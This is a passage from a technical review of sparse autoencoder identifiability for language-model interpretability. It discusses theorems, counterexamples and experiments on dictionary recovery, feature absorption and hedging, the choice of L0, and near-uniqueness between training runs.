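*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the true dictionary minimises the SAE loss. The autoencoder's encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and it has no offsets or $L_1$ penalty. The features are nonnegative, independent and identically distributed, and there are at least as many latents as features. If the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, and no two atoms have a positive inner product, the true atoms are an optimal solution and the encoder returns the correct codes.

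This is because, in this limit, almost every nonzero input is a multiple of one atom. That atom's latent returns the right strength, and the ReLU sets the other latents to zero because their inner products are zero or negative.

The condition on inner products is very restrictive, because at most $2n$ vectors in $n$ dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536 features, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms violates the condition no matter how rare the features are. With TopK and $k=1$, positive inner products between atoms would be harmless for inputs with a single feature, because the correct atom always has the largest inner product with the input.

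Cui and colleagues also claim that the solution is unique when there are exactly as many latents as features. They work through the case of two perpendicular features and then assert the general result. The rotated autoencoder above is a counterexample. It has four latents for four features, no two true atoms have a positive inner product, and every rotation gives zero loss. So in this setting extreme sparsity makes the true dictionary optimal, but making it the only optimum still requires a sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents.

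According to a further theorem, the true atoms remain optimal at ordinary levels of sparsity if the superposed features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The theorem also fails for the triangle. Suppose each of the three atoms at 120° is active half the time, always at strength 1. When one feature is active, the autoencoder with the true atoms reconstructs the input exactly. When two are active, it returns half the input. Multiplying all its weights by $\sqrt{1.2}$ raises every output by 20% and lowers the expected loss from 0.094 to 0.075. The atoms still point in the right directions, so this counterexample undermines the formula more than the broader point that the codes are wrong when features overlap.

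The paper illustrates that point with two examples. In the first, the atoms are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the true code $(0.5,1.0,0.8)$ comes out as $(0.5,0.2,0)$. In the second, the atoms form the triangle, and $(0.7,0.5,0.3)$ comes out as $(0.3,0,0)$. Cui and colleagues describe these as feature shrinking and feature vanishing. The encoder causes only part of this loss. In the first example, both codes produce the same activation, so no decoder could determine from it which code was the true one. In the second, the activation also has the sparser code $(0.4,0.2,0)$, which an ideal sparse solver would return. The difference between that code and $(0.3,0,0)$ is the encoder's error.

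In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer. This agrees with the general idea, although the test doesn't meet the inner-product condition, which allows at most 40 features in 20 dimensions. For less sparse data, the paper proposes weighting some dimensions of the reconstruction error more than others. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict from a written description when a latent fires, so a latent could score well without matching a true feature.

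### Adapting the biases during training

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, change the training procedure and prove that a version of it recovers the features. Each latent has a target for how often it should fire, and the algorithm enforces the target by adjusting the latent's offset, or bias:

1. Scale every input to length one, and train the weights on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty.
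2. At regular intervals, measure the fraction of recent inputs on which each latent fired.
3. If a latent fired more often than its target, lower its bias by a fraction of its largest recent input value.
4. If it almost never fired, raise its bias, using the average of these largest values over its group.

A latent with a low bias fires only on inputs that point strongly in its direction. Suppose it starts out slightly aligned with one true feature. Inputs that contain the feature are then more likely to make it fire, so they have more influence on its weights and move it closer to the feature. This makes the latent more selective.

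The process needs a latent that starts out closer to the feature than a typical random direction, so the proof assumes a wide autoencoder. In 1,536 dimensions, the inner product of a random direction with a given atom is typically about 0.026, but the best of 66,000 random directions reaches about 0.11.

The theorem assumes exact data made from sparse, nonnegative codes, and it allows more features than dimensions. Unlike Cui and colleagues' result, it describes how training proceeds as well as the best solution. It covers the version in which all latents have the same target, but in practice Chen and colleagues use several groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so that there are suitable latents for both common and rare features.

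Their definition of identifiability is looser than essential uniqueness. It lets a rival dictionary split a feature into several atoms, provided that some nonnegative combination of them points almost in the feature's direction. For example, a rival with atoms $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,-\tfrac12)$ counts as having the feature $(1,0)$ because the atoms sum to $(2,0)$, even though each atom is about 27° from the feature. A guarantee of identifiability in this sense therefore doesn't ensure that every true feature appears as a single latent.

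Chen and colleagues tested the grouped version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 66,000 latents and 100 million tokens. It reached about the same balance between sparsity and reconstruction as TopK, and a better one than an $L_1$ penalty. The results changed little with the number of groups and their targets once there were about ten groups and the highest target was large enough. These results are useful in practice, but Qwen's true features are unknown, so the test couldn't check the theorem's recovery guarantee.

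### Tests with a known dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most direct tests of whether SAEs recover a dictionary. In their synthetic data, up to $k$ features are active at once, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random Gaussian matrix maps them to fewer dimensions. With 100 features and $k = 10$, the matrix maps to 47 dimensions.

The test data contain combinations of features that do not occur in training. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test set. One task is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

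They compared SAEs with FISTA, an iterative solver that alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and shrinking all the coefficients towards zero. The oracle version of FISTA is given the true dictionary. Another version learns its own by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, much like the alternating minimisation in the previous section. To compute the main score, they matched each learned latent with one true feature and averaged the correlations between the activations in each pair. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

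According to the paper's main results, the oracle scored at least 0.95 at every size up to 10,000 features, but the figure in the conclusion is 0.83. The oracle classified about 97% of the unfamiliar combinations correctly.

With 100 features, the learned version of FISTA improved from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. In problems with 50 to 200 features, FISTA became almost perfect as dimensions were added, while SAEs levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5. This is strong evidence of a training failure, because another method found the dictionary from the same data.

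### The collapse with more features

Learned FISTA's score also fell as the number of features grew, to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms, and the fraction of active latents in the TopK autoencoder that matched a truly active feature.

| Measure | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Atom similarity, learned FISTA | Above 0.9 | About 0.25 |
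| Atom similarity, TopK autoencoder | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Correct active latents, TopK autoencoder | 49% | 3% |

The similarities at 5,000 features may be no better than chance. If the number of dimensions followed the $2k\log(m/k)$ rule, there would be about 124, and the best match for a true atom among 5,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary at scale is the main open problem, but they trained these models on only 5,000 samples. With 5,000 or more atoms, a trivial dictionary with one atom per training sample fits perfectly and gives sparser codes than the true dictionary, so optimizing for sparsity on these data does not favor the true one. Even if a method avoided this trivial solution, each of 10,000 features would appear only about five times. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of how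 these methods would perform with enough data.

Nelson and colleagues' experiment with 82 million synthetic samples supports this reading, since their best autoencoders agreed almost perfectly between runs. However, the two studies differ in more than the amount of data. Nelson and colleagues' codes could be negative, whereas the strengths in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data are all positive and often close to zero.

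### Swapping the encoder

A poor score could come from the encoder or from the dictionary. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the decoder of each trained SAE and replaced its encoder with FISTA. After 100 steps, FISTA gave the same result whether it started from zero or from the SAE's own code, as expected for a convex problem.

The swap made little difference overall. The original encoders and both replacements scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Varying the sparsity penalty by a factor of more than a thousand didn't make the SAE dictionaries competitive. Their atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so even an accurate code for those atoms wouldn't accurately represent the true features.

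The TopK autoencoder with 100 features is an exception, because its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. Its atoms were good, with an average similarity of 0.93, and FISTA scored 0.87 with them on the unfamiliar combinations, but only about half of the latents that its own encoder activated were correct.

The swap also can't show what caused the bad atoms, because it replaces the encoder only after training. During training, a latent that fires on the wrong inputs pulls its atom towards the wrong features. The amortisation gap could therefore have caused some of the dictionary errors, even though a better encoder can't repair them afterwards. Learned FISTA uses accurate codes throughout training and finds much better atoms when there are only 100 features. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also update their dictionaries differently.

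The SAE atoms were still useful as a starting point. With 100 features, learned FISTA took about 50 rounds to reach a score of 0.94 from a random dictionary, but only five from the TopK dictionary. Both starting points led to the same final score. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 features and above.

### Classification on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms. For eight text-classification datasets, they trained a simple classifier on each method's codes and another on the raw activations. The average accuracies were:

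| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from learned FISTA | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Codes from a TopK autoencoder | 94.63% |

Learned FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while the autoencoder and the raw activations both scored 92.21%.

These results show that sparse coding is feasible with dictionaries of this size and loses little of the information the classifiers need. They are very weak evidence about recovery. A classifier can combine any number of latents, so it doesn't matter much whether any single latent matches a true feature. Even raw activations, which haven't been separated into features, come within 0.17 percentage points of the best method.

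The two measures diverged widely in the synthetic experiments. With 10,000 features, a supervised linear probe scored about 0.93 at ranking samples by the strength of feature 1 on unfamiliar combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but its average correlation with the true features was only 0.07. The Gemma datasets don't test unfamiliar combinations, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

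## Whether real activations meet the assumptions

The uniqueness theorems assume that each activation is a sum of a few atoms plus small noise, that every feature has a single direction, and that features occur in varied enough combinations. Most of them also assume that the researcher knows how many atoms there are and how many are active at once. Synthetic data satisfy these assumptions by construction. For language models, most of the evidence on whether the assumptions hold comes from trained SAEs, so an apparent violation may be a property of the activations or an error introduced by the autoencoder.

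### Unexplained error

Gao and colleagues found that SAE reconstruction error follows a power law in the number of latents plus a constant, so some error would remain at any width. If activations were sparse sums plus small noise, a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct them almost perfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what the unexplained error contains.

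Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the activations, so a typical error must be at least 10% of the activation's length. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem tolerated noise of only about 1.2%, even in the most favourable version of the six-atom ring.

The error also doesn't look like random noise. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to their error vectors, and it predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error can arise when an SAE reconstructs nothing along some direction, because its error there equals the activation's component along that direction. The direction could contain features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, or dense noise.

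As the autoencoders grew wider, the linear error shrank, which suggests that at least some of it came from unlearned features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. It was also harder to decompose, since new SAEs trained on the two parts left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error. That difference is modest, but it also suggests that unlearned features account for less of the nonlinear error.

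Engels and colleagues kept the learned atoms but replaced the encoder's codes with ones computed by gradient pursuit, a greedy method like orthogonal matching pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The amortisation gap therefore isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the atoms could still be wrong.

These experiments measure the errors of SAEs, but the best sparse dictionary might have a smaller error. In a test on the activations themselves, a linear probe predicted their squared length almost perfectly, as expected if the atoms are nearly perpendicular and each has a roughly fixed strength when active. But the probe would do about as well if every activation had one large component along the same direction, so this result is weak evidence of sparsity.

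The structure of the error matters for uniqueness. Independent noise averages out over many samples, but an error that depends on which features are active can shift an atom the same way in every sample, and more data won't correct the shift.

### Densely active latents

Some SAE latents fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these latents come from training or from something dense in the activations (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

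This experiment comes closer to testing the activations themselves because it changes them and keeps the training method fixed. Training choices can still add to the problem. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 small began to learn many dense latents at around $k=256$, and especially at $k=512$. These solutions resembled principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

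Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms, so each pair represents one dimension that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context. Others affect how confident the model is in its next-token prediction. It makes sense for a network to keep such information available at every token.

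A feature that is always active damages the uniqueness of every other atom. Suppose $a_0$ is active in every sample. For any feature $i$ and any number $t$,

$$x_0a_0+x_ia_i=(x_0-tx_i)\,a_0+x_i\,(a_i+ta_0).$$

Every support that contains $a_i$ also contains $a_0$, so replacing $a_i$ with $a_i+ta_0$ needs no additional active atoms. For the same reason, the singleton intersection property fails for every atom except $a_0$.

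A latent that fires on half the tokens doesn't cause this problem by itself, since the other features also occur without it. However, Sun and colleagues suspect that position directions carry information even when the latent is below its firing threshold. If the dense directions span only a small subspace, a researcher could handle them separately and still recover the part of each atom outside that subspace. Engels and colleagues similarly suggest an SAE with an extra channel for a few dense dimensions.

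### Features with more than one dimension

An atom has one direction, but some features may need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Reducible features might include location, which could split into independent latitude and longitude, and dog breed, which could split into separate breeds that are never active together.

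In "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", Engels et al. searched for irreducible multidimensional features by grouping SAE atoms that point in similar directions and examining what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the researchers' measures of irreducibility. They don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

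A continuous circle would make the dictionary ambiguous. Suppose that a feature takes every position on a circle equally often and that only one atom can be active. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms, the best reconstruction misses a fraction

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right)$$

of the squared length, which is 6.4% for 7 atoms and 1.7% for 14. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle gives the same error, so the data don't favour any particular set. Allowing two active atoms makes the reconstruction exact, but then any three atoms that positively span the plane will do.

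A wide SAE might also waste latents on such features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the error on a feature manifold (a curved set of points, such as a circle) falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it. If $\beta<\alpha$, the SAE could use too many latents on a few common features. For the circle above, $\beta$ is 2, but nobody knows the typical value of either exponent in real networks. In toy data where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs stopped improving early instead of continuing to cover the curve more finely.

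*The Geometric Wall* (2026) compares 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Measures of the activations' dimension and curvature predicted how quickly each layer's error fell as the SAEs got wider. This is consistent with features being curved, but a correlation across layers doesn't establish that any particular feature is curved.

Interventions give more direct evidence about the circles. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. In the early layers, changing only the day's position on the circle altered the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can use it.

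Engels and colleagues propose replacing the atom with a low-dimensional subspace, so that an activation is a sum of a few features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The goal is then to recover each subspace, without having to choose particular atoms inside it. In Mistral, the weekday plane they found by grouping SAE atoms worked almost as well for interventions as one they fitted using the correct days. It worked much better when they applied it two layers earlier.

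### Circles or separate states

A circular arrangement needn't be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that positions between days represent time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). They tested the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models without an SAE.

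They fitted a closed curve, or ring, through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation around it at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

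Prompts evenly split between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed near one day's spoke, the line from the ring's centre through that day, but moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter disappeared after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding text causes for all seven days alike.

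This is good evidence against a continuous weekday feature, but weekdays are a discrete concept, and colour or size might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why activations resist small changes in some regions, so low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a separate state.

The seven spokes meet at the centre of the ring rather than at zero, so all seven days share a component. Otherwise, the spokes resemble seven ordinary features, only one of which is active at a time, and data of that form could determine seven directions. Because of the shared component, a dictionary could represent Monday either with one atom that includes the component or with a general day-of-the-week atom plus a Monday atom. This ambiguity is a problem for any feature that is a special case of another.

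### A child that never occurs without its parent

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit atoms for a parent feature and a child feature, such as "dog" and "border collie". The child is active only when the parent is. If both always have strength 1, the samples are $p$ and $p+c$. Compare two dictionaries:

| Sample | Active atoms with $\{p,\,c\}$ | Active atoms with $\{p,\,p+c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only, $p$ | 1 | 1 |
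| Parent and child, $p+c$ | 2 | 1 |

The first dictionary generated the data, but the second reconstructs it more sparsely, so a method that looks for the sparsest exact reconstruction will choose the wrong dictionary, however much data it has.

Varying the strengths removes this advantage but doesn't restore uniqueness. For any $t$,

$$x_pp+x_cc=(x_p-tx_c)\,p+x_c\,(c+tp),$$

so a dictionary with $c+tp$ in place of $c$ never needs more active atoms. An $L_1$ penalty still favours the wrong dictionary. With all atoms scaled to length one, the sum of the coefficients is

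$$x_p+x_c\left(\sqrt{1+t^2}-t\right)$$

as long as $x_p\ge tx_c$. The true dictionary, with $t=0$, gives $x_p+x_c$, while $t=1$ gives only $x_p+0.41x_c$.

The singleton intersection property fails when a child feature occurs only with its parent, because all supports containing the child's atom then share at least two atoms. The data determine the parent's direction and the plane that the two atoms span, but not the child's direction within that plane. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires samples in which the child occurs with other features but without the parent.

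Language clearly contains such pairs. For example, every border collie is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. If a network has separate features for both members of such a pair, the child will never be active without the parent on ordinary text. It is less clear that the sparser dictionary is wrong for a real network. The network might have a direction for border collies as a whole, or one for what distinguishes them from other dogs, and we can't tell from activations alone which it uses.

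### Absorption in trained autoencoders

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs do learn the sparser dictionary. In a synthetic test with four perpendicular features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the child's latent learned the sum of the two atoms. The parent's latent kept the correct atom but stopped firing whenever the child was active. The paper introduced the term "feature absorption" for this effect.

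They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). It didn't fire on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter from the activation. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

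Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent's atom, switching off the latent had no significant effect. So the atom for "short" contains a part the model uses for spelling, just as $p+c$ contains $p$.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the method ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. These results concern what SAEs learn. They also depend on treating the probe's direction as the parent feature, which is reasonable but not certain.

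Sparsity can also favour dropping the children. In the model of Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, several children of one parent are active together, and an autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Confusingly, they use "absorption" for the case where a shared atom replaces the children. Suppose that $k$ children are active and each adds a perpendicular residual of length $\alpha$ to the shared direction. Using only the shared atom loses $\alpha^2k$ in squared error but saves $k-1$ penalties, so it is cheaper when

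$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

This is their formula for the boundary. In all 30 synthetic settings they tested, the observed transition was within 15% of it.

### Correlated features and too few latents

Features that merely tend to occur together are less of a problem in theory, because the supports can still identify both atoms as long as each feature sometimes occurs without the other. In synthetic experiments in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), SAEs with enough latents recovered two correlated features.

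With too few latents, an SAE mixes correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error, which they call feature hedging. In the simplest case, an SAE has one latent for a parent and a child, and the child is active in 20% of the parent's samples. Without offsets, the best atom is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are the average products of the two features' strengths when the parent is active. This eigenvector is proportional to $(1,0.24)$, about 13° away from the parent. The SAE they trained learned a ratio of about a quarter. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature.

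To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old atoms contained parts of features that had no latent, those parts should move into the new latents. So they measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536.

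This suggests that even quite wide SAEs have too few latents, although it only shows how SAEs respond to extra latents and doesn't measure how many features the activations contain. Old atoms could also move because a new latent takes over some of an old feature's inputs. Widening the SAE doesn't fully solve the problem, because absorption gets worse with width and the guarantee for oversized dictionaries weakens with every surplus atom.

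### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0, the average number of active latents, has a correct value, and that setting it incorrectly produces the wrong atoms. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur alone or together, with each of the three cases equally common, but the autoencoder can use only one atom per sample. The true atoms give an average squared error of 0.33, all of it from samples with both features. Tilting one atom 32° towards the other feature lowers the average to 0.13, because the error falls more on samples with both features than it rises on samples with only that atom's original feature. Schnass's example with a wrong $k$ failed for the same reason.

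Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true atoms. At an L0 of 18, some atoms were wrong but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss.

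Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training also gave the correct atoms, but starting low and raising it didn't. These features were perpendicular, so the test is easier than one with superposition, and interference can't explain an SAE's failure on it.

The correct L0 for a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their synthetic data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

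The estimate is indirect, and the curves are sometimes too flat to give a precise value. There may be no single correct L0, since in one layer of Gemma an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. But if 200 is roughly right, real activations are far denser than many of the guarantees allow. For 32,768 atoms in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the coherence condition can cover at most 25 active features. The rough threshold for typical codes in a random dictionary is about 430, so recovery might still be possible.

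A low L0 may also explain part of the dark matter. The main breakdown by Engels and colleagues used SAEs with an L0 of about 60, and the nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. Some of that error could come from ordinary features that the SAE left inactive because its L0 was too low.

### Building the hierarchy into the model

Structured sparsity replaces the assumption that supports vary with a rule about which supports are possible. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes tree-structured sparse coding, which imposes a hierarchy on the active atoms. In the strictest version, a child atom can be active only if its parent is.

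This rule removes the advantage of the dictionary $\{p,p+c\}$, because the second atom can no longer represent $p+c$ alone. It doesn't make the child's atom unique, though. For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$p+c=(1-t)\,p+(c+tp),$$

and both atoms are active, as the rule requires. If we also assume that the child's atom is perpendicular to its parent's, only $t=0$ remains. Whether networks arrange their features this way is a separate empirical question.

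Some results on synthetic data are encouraging. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase* discusses an encoder, similar to matching pursuit, that captured hierarchical features ordinary SAEs missed, including features perpendicular to their parents. Other designs learn the links between parent and child features along with the atoms, and *Tree SAE* (2026) also tries to learn a hierarchy.

A Matryoshka SAE trains its first few latents, as well as successively larger groups, to reconstruct the activation on their own. This discourages a general latent from leaving gaps for specific ones, because the smaller groups don't include the specific latents. Chanin and colleagues found that this design reduces absorption but increases hedging, since the smallest group is effectively a very narrow SAE. In the one-latent example above, the loss for that group would favour an atom 13° away from the parent. Reweighting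 the groups' losses improved the balance but eliminated neither problem.

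## Measuring near-uniqueness in trained sparse autoencoders

Researchers can compare two sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model activations, even though they can't compare either learned dictionary with the model's true features. Nelson and colleagues base their account of uniqueness on this comparison. They give conditions under which two trained autoencoders must nearly agree, and they modify the autoencoder to try to meet those conditions.

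### Agreement between runs

Suppose two autoencoders, trained independently on the same distribution of activations, have encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $A$ and $A'$. Nelson and colleagues call the model nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the latents and possibly flips their signs satisfies

$$\|f(y)-\Pi f'(y)\|\le\varepsilon_z\ \text{ for almost every }y,\qquad \|A-A'\Pi^{\top}\|\le\varepsilon_A.$$

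This definition is essential uniqueness with a second autoencoder in place of the true dictionary. It is useful only when the two tolerances are set to small values, because any two autoencoders with bounded codes satisfy it if the tolerances are large enough.

Agreement between runs is necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it. If matched atoms from two runs are 36° apart, no true atom can be less than 18° from both. But a method could also return the same wrong dictionary every time, for example one in which a child feature's atom has absorbed its parent's. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum" and don't claim that it shows recovery of a particular ground truth.

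### The same atoms with different codes

The definition covers codes as well as atoms because two solutions can share a dictionary but have different codes, as the earlier example of four atoms in a plane showed. The full construction works for any $k\ge2$ and at least $k+2$ atoms. The first $k$ atoms are perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_k$. Two more atoms point along $e_{k-1}+\kappa e_k$ and $\kappa e_{k-1}+e_k$, with $0<\kappa<1$, and any further atoms lie in the span of the first $k$.

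For any encoder with this dictionary, the reconstruction of an input lies in the span of $e_1,\dots,e_k$, so we can write it using either those $k$ atoms or $e_1,\dots,e_{k-2}$ and the two oblique atoms. Both codes give the same reconstruction, and so the same error, as the encoder's own code. If the reconstruction has a nonzero component in the plane of $e_{k-1}$ and $e_k$, the two codes have different supports, so at least one of them differs in support from the encoder's code.

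For example, let $k=2$ and $\kappa=\tfrac12$. The vector $e_1+e_2$ has a code with strength 1 on each perpendicular atom and another with strength 0.75 on each oblique atom. Both rewritings are linear, so even a one-step encoder could learn either. Requiring nonnegative codes would remove some of the ambiguity, because writing $e_1$ alone with the oblique atoms takes coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75.

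The theorem proves that such a dictionary exists but gives no reason to think that training produces one, so the paper needs experiments to support its claim that separate runs are likely to differ.

### Approximate RIP

Ordinary RIP would rule out this ambiguity, but it covers every set of $2k$ atoms, which is too many to check. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version, aRIP, that covers only the sets the data produce. If two inputs are drawn independently and $S$ is the union of their supports, aRIP requires that, with probability one, the RIP inequality holds with constant $\delta$ for every code on the atoms $A_S$. When $\delta<1$, two different codes on observed supports can't produce the same reconstruction. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem similarly required the atoms in the union of two supports to be linearly independent, and aRIP measures how far they are from dependence.

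For one pair of inputs with 40 active latents each, the smallest possible $\delta$ is the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue of $A_S^{\top}A_S$, a matrix with at most 80 rows. A training set of 512 million activations contains about $10^{17}$ pairs. That is too many to check in full, so a researcher would have to sample them, but it is far fewer than the roughly $10^{170}$ sets involved in ordinary RIP.

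The theorem assumes that both autoencoders satisfy aRIP and reconstruct almost every input to within $\varepsilon$. It also makes two assumptions about the codes:

- **Richness.** For each atom, some two observed supports have that atom and no other in common. This is a stricter form of the singleton intersection property, which may use more than two supports.
- **Diversity.** The codes on each observed support fill a region of positive volume in $k$ dimensions, with a density that stays above some positive number.

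Under these assumptions, the atoms and codes of the two autoencoders differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The proof proceeds as Hillar and Sommer's does, from matching subspaces to matching atoms.

These conditions concern the trained autoencoders rather than the true dictionary, so two autoencoders could satisfy all of them and still agree on the wrong atoms.

### The corrected assumption

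Nelson and colleagues added the diversity assumption to fix a gap in the paper's main proof. They found the gap after the machine learning conference ICML 2026 had accepted the paper, when they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help translate its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

To match a subspace of one autoencoder with a subspace of the other, the proof needs $k$ samples with well-spread codes that share one support in the first autoencoder and one support in the second. The original assumption was only that each support has $k$ samples with well-spread codes. For $k=2$, suppose the first autoencoder codes two samples on atoms 1 and 2, while the second codes them on two different pairs of atoms. The samples span the plane of atoms 1 and 2, but they don't show that any single pair of atoms in the second autoencoder spans it.

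The new assumption allows a pigeonhole argument that closes the gap. The second autoencoder has at most $\binom mk$ supports, so one of them must cover at least $1/\binom mk$ of the region that the first autoencoder's codes fill. Any part of that region with positive volume contains $k$ well-spread codes.

The Lean version also showed that the proof doesn't need two of the paper's other assumptions. It doesn't derive the spread of the codes from the new diversity assumption, so that part of the repair has only a written proof so far.

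### Changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues modify the TopK autoencoder in stages. They start with AbsTopK, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derived from a standard iterative method for sparse coding. One step of that method, starting from zero, with the code required to be nonnegative and $k$-sparse, gives a TopK encoder. Without the nonnegativity requirement, the same step keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. A single latent can then be positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

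A TopK autoencoder needs two latents with opposite atoms to do this. If some inputs activate one latent and other inputs activate the second, aRIP fails because the two atoms sum to zero.

The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty on overlaps between atoms that compete for the same input. A multistep version also replaces the encoder with five rounds of

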